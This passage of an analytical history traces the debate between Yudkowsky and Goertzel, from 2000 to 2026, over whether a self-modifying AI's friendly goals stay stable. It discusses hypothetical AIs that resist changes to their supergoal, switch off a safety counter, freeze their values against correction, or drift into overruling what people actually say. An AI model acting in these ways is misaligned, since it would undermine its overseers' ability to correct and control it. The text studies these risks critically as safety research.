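He did not think external reference was enough. An AI much cleverer than its programmers could predict everything they would tell it, so their words would no longer give it any information. It would then have to consider why they would say those things and whether their reasons were good. He called the influences behind a person's moral judgements *shapers*. The AI also needed *causal validity semantics*, the ability to treat its own goal system as the product of a fallible process, which might have got the basic design wrong as well as the details.

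In June 2002 Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. The programmer tells Aileen that if its conclusions horrify its programmers, it should usually assume that they are right. Somebody can probably correct the mistake later if Aileen wrongly defers to them, but perhaps nobody can if it wrongly defies them. Aileen objects that in such a case its own basic reasoning would lead it to believe it was correct. The programmer has to try two explanations before Aileen can accept the rule.

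Aileen's objection is the best one in the conversation. An AI can use its model of fallible programmers to find their mistakes only if those mistakes have not also corrupted the model. Yudkowsky answered this by writing an Aileen who accepts a good argument, but a badly built AI might not accept one. He still felt "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable, meaning that the AI should be able to recognise as a fault any fault he could imagine. The design had by then survived two years of his own scrutiny, but nobody had tested it in a program.

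### Which safeguards at which stage

Yudkowsky accepted that a company could start writing code before its safety design was complete. He recommended that a commercial project that seriously expected its AI to surpass people add each structural safeguard one step before the AI's development made it necessary. For the detailed content of Friendliness, the project could do only the tenth of the work that gave nine-tenths of the benefit. He wanted the Singularity Institute, which had no customers, to work two or more steps ahead and to do the remaining nine-tenths of the work as well.

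| When the AI can | It should already have |
|---|---|
| Improve itself repeatedly, however primitive it is | A counter that stops it if it improves too much unsupervised |
| Resist changes to its supergoal, or see a reason to | Uncertainty about the supergoal, and the belief that its programmers are usually right about it |
| Make decisions that depend on why its programmers' statements count as evidence | A model of the influences behind their moral judgements |
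| Understand its own design, or doubt the basis of its goals | The ability to conceive that its goal system is badly designed |
| Reason with any real general intelligence | All of these, working and tested |

The counter in the first row was the safeguard that took the least effort. If a program normally made 1,000 small improvements a day, it would stop seeking more after 50,000 that no programmer had approved, and would save its state and shut down at 51,000. The programmers could approve a day's changes with one command, or take a two-week holiday without reaching either limit. Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a rise in ability caused by a few very good improvements, and that a mature AI might switch the counter off unless it understood the reason for it. The counter was still worth having, because a team would want to know if its program had changed drastically overnight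 for any reason.

Yudkowsky thought even the earliest self-improving programs should have had a precaution like the counter. When Douglas Lenat first ran Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, nothing would have restrained it in a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists investigated the remote possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. Nobody could do such a calculation for Eurisko, which is a reason for precautions that take little effort, like the counter. It is a weaker reason for precautions that take much more effort, since nobody could calculate their benefit either.

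By this schedule, Webmind needed very little safety design in 2000. Yudkowsky wrote that no commercial system was likely to threaten humanity "as of April 2001". He mainly wanted companies to build a goal system to which the later safeguards could be added. That might have been hard for Goertzel, because he planned to give his Webminds several sources of happiness, including creating patterns, satisfying users and pleasing each other, with no single goal above them.

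### How readers received the book

Yudkowsky printed praise from two well-known readers at the front of version 1.0. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation* and chaired the Foresight Institute, wrote that the Singularity Institute had "begun to fill in" one of the greatest blanks in the picture of humanity's future. Goertzel called the book "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The page lists him as Webmind's chief technology officer, but the company had closed in April, so he had probably read one of the drafts. Neither man said the design would work or that other projects should adopt it.

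The book's policy chapter was easier to attack. Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he expected Congress to pass something "completely unworkable", such as unbreakable laws for robots. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the best researchers to have the most advanced projects. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky's own reasoning about hardware supports this criticism. If cheaper computing gradually lets less able people build an AI, the leading project will not always have the best researchers. Yudkowsky proposed to finish a Friendly AI before that happened, which left no plan in case he was late.

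Searches found no comment from these years in which Wang or Voss directly addressed the book. The closest is a May 2003 message from Durant Schoon, a list member who supported Yudkowsky. Schoon wrote that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to ensure that it could look after its own values. He added that Goertzel and Voss were known to hold opposing views, but did not give Voss's reasons. He thought the dispute on the list might be about when to work on Friendliness, since people agreed that somebody had to.

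Goertzel's own reservations are better documented. In January 2001 he read an early version that argued against expecting human vices in an AI but only summarised the design. In his online diary, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) agreed that AIs would probably be free of human aggression and jealousy. He found the case that they would stay friendly weaker, and thought friendliness might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list". He expected AIs to find each other more interesting than people, and to compete for computing power even if they all had the same goal, because they would disagree about how to reach it.

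Yudkowsky asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all if it could foresee such competition, and why it would let the copies' goals change. Goertzel answered that an AI might test a risky improvement on a copy before adopting it. He thought the first AIs able to reproduce would take care to keep their offspring Friendly, but doubted that the 99th generation would. (He and Yudkowsky returned to this drift of goals in 2002.)

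This was a more serious danger than any he had acknowledged in October, and it didn't require an evil AI or an evil owner. It could have led him to put safety first, but he also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what there was to lose. That same month he wrote that he did not see "human-ness itself as a virtue". He valued intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, and believed they would flourish in whatever came after people. He thought a future in which humanity dwindled could still be good, so for him L was smaller. That reply covers a gradual replacement by admirable successors, but not a faulty AI that takes off within weeks and cares about none of those things.

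Goertzel's belief in a slow rise also cannot explain his order of work for long, because by February 2002 he expected a hard takeoff from the finished Novamente. He took Friendliness seriously enough to plan a goal for it in Novamente, which he described in *Novamente goal system* as very close to Yudkowsky's idea. But he kept developing the program while the theory was unsettled.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky never settled the matter. Years later, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but had found no clear logical argument that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably take off and end in disaster. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks disaster is likely, but the 2001 case for overdesign required only a small chance of disaster.

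## Whether Novamente's goals would stay friendly, 2002

In March 2002 Goertzel turned his doubt about the 99th generation of AIs into an argument about his own program, Novamente. Yudkowsky had asked him to explain its goal system, but Goertzel had put off answering because he found it hard to describe without the rest of the program. On 8 March, while editing a chapter of the Novamente manuscript, he wrote a short section on Friendly AI and sent the unpolished draft to SL4.

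### Friendliness as a node in the network

Novamente's goals were nodes in the same network as the rest of its knowledge, and they had no fixed ranking. Goertzel thought two settings could give the goal MaximizeFriendliness nearly the rank that Friendliness had in CFAI. The program would constantly feed activation to MaximizeFriendliness, so that it always had a large share of the program's attention. It would also favour new links that made other goals subgoals of MaximizeFriendliness.

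Suppose the program has a goal of answering a doctor's questions. Once a link connects this goal to MaximizeFriendliness, the program treats answering the doctor as one way of being friendly. If other goals get similar links, the network comes to resemble Yudkowsky's hierarchy, even though nobody designed it as a hierarchy.

The resemblance is incomplete because a goal in Novamente, unlike a subgoal in CFAI, could receive activation from other sources and keep some of its force after its link to Friendliness had weakened. Friendliness would also dominate only while the two settings stayed the same, and a program that rewrites itself can change them.

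### How a goal could drift

Goertzel's main objection applied to both designs. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose chief goal was Friendliness would choose changes to itself that made it more Friendly, so the goal would probably survive. Goertzel thought it almost inevitable that one of those changes would make the AI slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. The AI would then use its poorer judgement to choose the next change, and the errors might accumulate.

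He added that the goal could drift even if the AI made no error. A node in Novamente got its meaning from its links to other nodes, and a major self-modification would change many of those links. Suppose the Friendliness node is linked to "consent", and the AI revises "consent" to include whatever people would agree to if they knew more. The revision is defensible, and the Friendliness node looks unchanged, but the AI may now consider it Friendly to overrule what people actually say.

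Goertzel expected that giving the program a further goal of never letting the concept of Friendliness change would fail, because the program would have to hold constant nearly everything the concept was linked to, which would prevent it from improving much. He allowed that a superhuman AI might discover a way around the problem, but by then its concept of Friendliness might already have moved away from the programmers'.

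Searches found no direct reply by Yudkowsky to the March message, but his earlier writing contains an answer to part of it and a worry that supports the rest. In *Summary*, a February 1999 message about possible AI disasters, he advised designers to justify an AI's goals and so spread them through its whole store of knowledge. He wrote that an arbitrary goal falls apart when damaged, but "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates." Goertzel thought spreading a goal through the network exposed it to every change there, while Yudkowsky thought spreading the goal protected it.

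Either can be right, depending on how much of the network the goal needs. Suppose a goal rests on five separate justifications, and a modification has one chance in a thousand of damaging each. If the goal needs all five, it survives with a probability of 0.995. If the AI can rebuild the goal from any three, the chance of losing it is about one in 100 million. These figures assume that the five fail independently, but a change to the way the AI reasons could damage all of them together.

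Yudkowsky's own worry dates from September 2000. He noticed that the best way to play chess is the same whether a program's supergoal is friendly or hostile. Most tasks are like this, so the system would learn a great deal about its subgoals and very little about Friendliness, which might stay "crystalline and brittle". If so, the top of the goal hierarchy would lack the rich connections that were supposed to let a damaged goal regenerate.

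### An illustration: a thousand modifications

The following figures are invented and do not come from the exchange. Suppose each self-modification has a probability of 0.999 of leaving the concept of Friendliness intact, independently of the others. The probability that it survives a thousand of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An AI that is 99.9 per cent reliable at each step therefore probably loses the concept at some point. If the system can correct errors, the result is very different and depends on how the correction works.

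| Assumption about errors | Chance the concept is intact after 1,000 modifications | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing catches them | 0.37 | Practically zero |
| The AI catches 99 per cent before adopting a change | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| The chance of an error halves with every 100 modifications | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Errors stay as frequent, but each later modification has a 10 per cent chance of repairing a damaged concept | 0.99 | 0.99 |

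Catching most errors in advance only delays the loss of the concept. To keep it indefinitely, the AI must either make errors less and less often or repair the damage afterwards. In the third row, about half of the total risk falls in the first 100 modifications, when the AI is least capable.

Goertzel's argument depends on the first row or something worse, since each error also weakens the judgement needed to catch the next one. He understood Yudkowsky to be assuming something like the third row, where an AI would make too few mistakes to drift by the time it could rewrite itself in a sophisticated way. CFAI also aimed at the fourth, because an AI that treats its description of Friendliness as an estimate has a reason to keep correcting it. A damaged AI can repair itself only if it can still recognise the damage. If its standard for Friendliness has changed too, the chance of repair falls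 to zero and the fourth row becomes the same as the first.

### "Supergoal stability"

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about this in May, under the subject line "supergoal stability". Goertzel's side survives in a passage in Yudkowsky's reply of 3 May. Goertzel wrote that anyone who has worked with complex nonlinear systems knows how hard it is to predict their stability from first principles. He said that plausible arguments about the stability of the weather had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference grows until it affects everything. An error of one part in a million that doubles at every step is as large as the thing itself after 20 steps. Goertzel did not claim that goal systems were chaotic, but he thought that everyone's intuitions about them, including his own, were probably wrong. He thought the real study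 of their stability would begin when people had AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment with.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He answered that a Friendly AI would be an intelligent being that made choices, and that nobody could create one by thinking of it as a complex nonlinear system. If an observer of the finished AI saw only a goal system following complicated dynamics, and not "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself", the designers would have failed. He argued that people who pictured self-improvement as random drift would overlook the forces that made it nonrandom.

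He also said his position was hard to explain. Moral arguments would persuade a Friendly AI that already existed, but a designer could not use them to build one, because the machinery that responds to them is part of what has to be built. He thought it more useful to compare the task to creating one's own philosophy than to commanding a person or making a tool. But he said a designer eventually had to give up all such comparisons, because each one leads people to expect behaviour that nobody has yet put into the machine.

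That warning is sound, and it applies to his own reply. He described the AI he hoped to build, a mind that understands philosophy and wants to improve, but Goertzel had asked whether a real program would stay like that. A nonlinear system can also make choices, as the human brain does.

Yudkowsky was right that random drift is a poor model if something pulls the system back. Suppose each modification moves the AI's concept of Friendliness one unit in a random direction along a line. After a thousand modifications, it will typically be about 32 units from where it started. If the AI also closes a tenth of its distance from the starting point each time, the typical distance stays at a little over 2 units however long the process continues. A weak pull is therefore enough if it is always towards the right place. Yudkowsky said such forces would exist, but he did not identify them in his reply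 or show that they would be strong enough.

Goertzel's proposal to wait for experiments has a weakness too. Experiments on an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee might show whether simple goals survive simple changes, but not what happens when a program understands its own design better than its makers do, which was the case in dispute.

### Abstract values at the top

The same month, Goertzel (2002) set out his own approach in an essay, *Thoughts on AI Morality*. He asked which moral systems were likely to last among AIs, and how people could give an AI a system they approved of. He began by distinguishing basic values from the derived values that people draw from them. Nearly all human cultures value human life, for example, but they draw very different rules from it about abortion and capital punishment. A basic value for one species may be a derived value for another. An AI whose basic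 value was life in general might value human life as a special rule, much as people value cows.

Goertzel believed that minds tend towards a structure he called the *dual network*, in which abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and control them. He acknowledged that real value systems are partly webs, in which derived values support basic ones. Yudkowsky had put Friendliness to humans at the top, with more general values such as creativity below it. Goertzel considered this upside down. He thought self-modification would soon rearrange any such system into a dual network, so a designer who started with Friendliness on top was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval". He thought Yudkowsky's approach was extremely likely to go wrong, and supposed that Yudkowsky considered this fairly unlikely. He admitted that nobody had a theory for calculating the odds, and that the dual network was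 itself a hypothesis.

The objection also counts against his own March message, in which he described two settings for making Friendliness Novamente's top goal.

In the essay, Goertzel divided the basic values he wanted into easy and hard ones. The easy values were creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of them, preserving old ones that had proved useful, and keeping the system healthy. A program can measure these mathematically from the start. Novamente's programmers could wire its PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals, to respond when the program created a pattern. Goertzel would have liked to leave out self-preservation, which the AI could in theory derive from its other values, but his team had found that an early program needs to register at once that using up all its memory is bad.

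The hard values included compassion and the happiness of living beings. An infant AI has no concept of happiness, so there is nothing to wire to the PleasureNode. By the time it has formed the concept, its mind may be so complex that nobody can find the concept and connect it without distorting it. Goertzel therefore preferred teaching. Human teachers would directly increase the system's pleasure when it was around living things and happy people. To learn from this, Novamente would need senses good enough to recognise life and emotion. It had no such senses, and Goertzel had put off that work for at least a couple of years.

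Goertzel thought the easy values were the most likely to survive repeated self-modification and narrow rules such as "be good to humans" the least likely. He placed the hard values in between, with "at least a prayer of survival".

The main problem with the scheme, as his ranking shows, is that the values he expected to last protect people least. An AI that wanted new and diverse patterns could get more of them by turning a city into computers, and none of the easy values would give it a reason to spare the inhabitants. Goertzel saw part of this danger and warned that a system which never learned to recognise human happiness might become superhumanly intelligent and devote itself to mathematics and weather data. The training also has a gap, because the system learns what makes its teachers reward it, which may be the sight of smiling people rather than their happiness.

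### Yudkowsky on middle-level goals

Yudkowsky (2002) responded on 6 May in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*. He picked out the claim about abstraction as new to their discussions, though he did not offer a complete commentary. He had read the Novamente manuscript, which few outsiders had seen, and thought the idea came from the many little arrows in it that showed simpler patterns dominating complex ones.

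He objected that Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of events. A microscope is a kind of instrument, so "instrument" is the more general category. But someone who wants to cure a disease may need a microscope, and a microscope is not a kind of cure. Goals depend on one another through cause and effect, so their order of abstraction does not determine which goal serves which.

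The criticism also applies to Goertzel's March message, in which he represented subgoals by inheritance links. In Novamente's probabilistic logic, such a link would presumably record how often satisfying one goal coincides with satisfying the other. Satisfying one goal can coincide with satisfying another without causing it, so a program that chose its subgoals from these links would sometimes pursue useless ones.

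Yudkowsky then argued that goals tend to concern things at a level between the very abstract and the very concrete, which psychologists call *basic-level categories*. "Chair" is an example. A person can picture a chair and knows how to sit on one, but cannot picture furniture in general and seldom needs to think about a particular style of rocking chair. Basic-level categories are convenient for planning because they are easy to imagine and act on. He thought much of Friendliness was already at this level for people, and that an AI could develop into a mind for which this was also true.

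Even if the central ideas were very abstract, Yudkowsky did not think it would be very hard to keep them stable. The AI would need feedback from experience, which could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes or no button. It would also need known connections between the abstract ideas and more concrete ones. A programmer might confirm, for instance, that an AI was right to count a lie as a failure of respect.

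His point about cause and effect is strong. The argument from the middle level is weaker, because it mostly concerns subgoals. The fact that people plan in terms of chairs and meals doesn't show at what level their deepest values lie, or whether an easily pictured goal survives changes to the mind that pictures it. Feedback from a yes or no button can correct an abstract idea only while the programmers understand what they are judging and the AI accepts their verdict. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both relied on teachers, but Yudkowsky expected the AI to outgrow its need for them without losing what they had taught it.

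### Keeping the AI in friendly company

Goertzel doubted that Novamente's goals could stay friendly. In March he had suggested that perhaps the only way to keep its idea of Friendliness acceptable to people was for it to interact continually with friendly people. He reasoned that people tend to share the definitions of those they often meet, and that this is a large part of what culture is.

The proposal's one merit is that the people are outside the program, so an error in its judgement does not automatically spread to theirs. They can therefore make the repair listed in the fourth row of the table when the AI can no longer detect the damage.

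Goertzel's remedy works only if the AI has contact with people often enough. If its concept of friendliness has a 0.999 chance of surviving each modification, the concept has a 99 per cent chance of being intact when the AI consults people after ten modifications, but only a 37 per cent chance after a thousand. The remedy would therefore be weakest in a hard takeoff, when the AI would modify itself much faster but people would talk and think at the same speed as before.

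The AI must also have a reason to conform to people's definition of "friendly". People adopt each other's definitions partly because they depend on each other, and a superintelligent program might not depend on anyone. It could understand what people meant by "friendly" without caring about it, as a historian can explain a code of honour without living by it. Contact with people helps to preserve the concept, but the program must also keep friendliness as a goal. People might also gradually adopt the AI's definitions, in which case they would still agree with it and nobody would notice that both sides' definitions had changed.

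Goertzel's May essay supplies evidence for this last possibility. He observed that Americans had the same biology as 150 years earlier but judged a woman's adultery far less harshly. Constant contact with each other throughout that period had kept their values roughly alike but had not stopped those values from changing.

In March, Goertzel did not say who the friendly people should be. Hibbard later proposed that the teachers of young AIs should be well-adjusted people whom the public could monitor and who had passed the kind of screening used for those in control of major weapons. Such screening would exclude some bad teachers, but people who passed it could still disagree about abortion. Goertzel did not claim that contact with people would guarantee that Novamente stayed friendly.

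### Hibbard's critique and the opposite danger

In December 2002 Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness, on grounds that seemed to contradict Goertzel's. He wrote that a simple system trained by rewards "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself. It judges every proposed change by its present values, so it rejects any change to those values, including improvements. Hibbard accepted the description but considered it an advantage, since the machine would be locked into serving human happiness. He remarked that Goertzel had raised exactly the opposite objection, that values might drift.

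The same machine's values can drift at first and freeze later. An AI that cannot yet predict the effects of its own changes may alter its values by accident. Once it can predict them, it will protect whatever values it has by then. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes a later essay by Yudkowsky, "What I Think, If Not Why", which describes this sequence. In his account, an AI improves itself haphazardly, with some drift, until it is clever enough to guarantee its improvements, and then its values freeze for ever. He had thus accepted much of Goertzel's objection, but only for the early stage.

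Hibbard published his critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines in May 2003. He complained that they neglected politics and told an AI to correct "mistaken" goals without any rigorous standard for what counts as mistaken. By the definition in CFAI, an AI could determine what Friendliness was only after it knew most of humanity well enough to separate what people share from what is individual. That would require superintelligence, and until then the programmers could give the AI whatever values they liked.

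Yudkowsky replied the next day that CFAI was "confessedly incomplete", and that it was alarming not to have the whole specification. He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI receives through its senses, and computations it can perform. He also agreed that the theory would not be complete until it specified how to teach the AI. He conceded nothing on politics, arguing that people who fought over which values an AI should have were only fighting over who got to commit suicide, because none of them could yet make an AI do what they intended.

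The missing standard also matters for drift. In the same reply Yudkowsky said that a morality frozen in time would be deadly, and that a Friendly AI must be able to improve its morality as individuals and civilisations do. If so, an AI whose concept of Friendliness never changed would also be a failure, and the chance of keeping that concept "intact" is the wrong thing to measure. A test would need to distinguish moral growth from damage, and in 2003 neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel had one. Hibbard's criterion of human happiness at least gave a machine something definite to check, but it would have frozen one theory of the good into the machine.

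A long discussion followed on SL4. Goertzel suggested that much of it came down to how quickly each person expected the singularity to develop.

### From the "Scary Idea" to metagoals

Goertzel later served for a time as head of research at the Singularity Institute, and he and Yudkowsky tried to reconcile their views without much success. In his 2010 essay on the institute's "Scary Idea", Goertzel divided the case for disaster into four claims: that a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly; that an AI with roughly human values would quickly lose them; that a hard takeoff was fairly likely; and that a hard takeoff would probably end badly unless it began from a provably Friendly design. He found the first claim plausible and agreed much less with the rest. He now thought human values "fairly robust", because they had evolved and already existed in many forms. The economist Robin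 Hanson quoted the essay at length in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*.

This differs greatly from his view in 2002, when he thought Friendliness extremely likely to fail under self-modification. The two positions are compatible if broad human values last but a narrow rule about being good to humans does not. But people who fear for their lives rely on the narrow rule. Hanson, who also did not support the institute's plan, expected competition to produce creatures with values different from ours, and thought this acceptable, if not ideal.

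By 2012 Goertzel was using the instability of goals as a reason for optimism. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel answered with an "interdependency thesis" that intelligence and goals strongly affect each other in practice. He expected the real world to subvert the goal of a superintelligence built only to calculate the digits of pi, and to replace it with a less idiotic one. Muehlhauser asked why an intelligent system would decide that its own goal was stupid, when keeping the goal is the surest way to achieve it.

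Goertzel did not answer this directly. If contact with the world can dislodge a foolish goal, as he argued, it may also dislodge a kind one. He needed goals to drift mostly in a good direction but gave no mechanism that would make them do so. He felt strongly that his OpenCog system would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but said he could rationally defend only the claim that it might.

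Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, tried to supply such a mechanism. A *metagoal* is a goal about how the system manages its goals, for example that they should stay the same or change only gradually. He rejected fixed rules and unchangeable code, since a clever system could work around them or persuade somebody to remove them. He relied partly on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process that turns one version of the system into the next, and d the distance between two versions. If there is a number c below 1 such that

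d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y)

for all x and y, then repeated application of F leads to a single fixed point, a version that F leaves unchanged. With c = 0.9, a deviation from that point shrinks to about half of one per cent after 50 modifications.

Yudkowsky had said this kind of pull would separate self-improvement from random drift. However, the theorem guarantees only that the system settles, not that it settles somewhere good. In its standard form, the end point depends on F, wherever the system starts. The builders could therefore give the AI perfectly friendly goals and still lose them if F led elsewhere. Goertzel only sketched his proofs. He thought the most promising route was for AIs to reach a stable balance of values while working with many different communities of people, which is similar to his 2002 remedy. He compared this with Yudkowsky's later idea of "coherent extrapolated volition",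 meaning what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Mindplex's hostile review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with current techniques would almost certainly cause human extinction. In his comments on a draft of the book, which have the same title, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described Yudkowsky's decades-long warning as being about an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of "whatever strange goal it ended up with".

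Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, replied that builders start from some version of human values, rather than picking minds at random, and give the AI the purpose of serving at least some people. He added that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, since mammals are cleverer and kinder than reptiles, and people have broader sympathies than most mammals. The comparison is weak, because mammals evolved to care for their young and an AI did not. Goertzel had drawn the opposite lesson from human behaviour in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, where he hoped that AIs would not feel about people as most people feel about cows and sheep. In the later essay, he also pointed out that training visibly influences how language models behave. It does, but this shows that people can teach values to a system, not that the system would keep them while rewriting itself.

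Goertzel accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but its thesis covers only AI built with current techniques. He doesn't think those techniques are enough for human-level AGI, because he believes language models lack the architecture for it. He is building his own system, Hyperon, on different principles. The book's thesis therefore applies less directly to Hyperon than to the models he criticises, although Yudkowsky would hardly consider Hyperon safe for that reason.

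In 2026 Goertzel was more cautious about stability than this essay suggests. In a recorded debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira asked him how goals could survive self-modification. Goertzel said he had convinced himself mathematically that a system above a certain level of intelligence could very probably keep its beneficial goals, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had no such proof for a system only just as intelligent as a human. He had also tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty, but had not "quite managed to yet".

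Yudkowsky's sequence, in which goals drift and then freeze, puts the danger in the same period. Shapira made this connection by suggesting that the first versions might stabilise on something horrible. Goertzel replied that the main obstacle was the lack of a formal model of the human world, without which nobody could prove what an early AGI would do to it. He still expected good results from the right architecture and a good upbringing, and cited his three grown-up children, who had turned out pretty nice people. Shapira objected that it was hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said that an AI's designers would have to build it in too.

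By the time of the debate, Goertzel also had a self-modifying program to experiment on, as he had wanted in 2002. OmegaCLAW combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstands what its users want, and it has occasionally broken itself by changing its code. His team therefore had it make a clone and try each change on the clone first. This catches changes that stop the program from running, but it is less likely to catch a slight shift in what the program counts as helping people, because the clone would still work normally. OmegaCLAW didn't yet have the goal system he meant to use to test for such a shift, but he planned to add it by the end of the summer.
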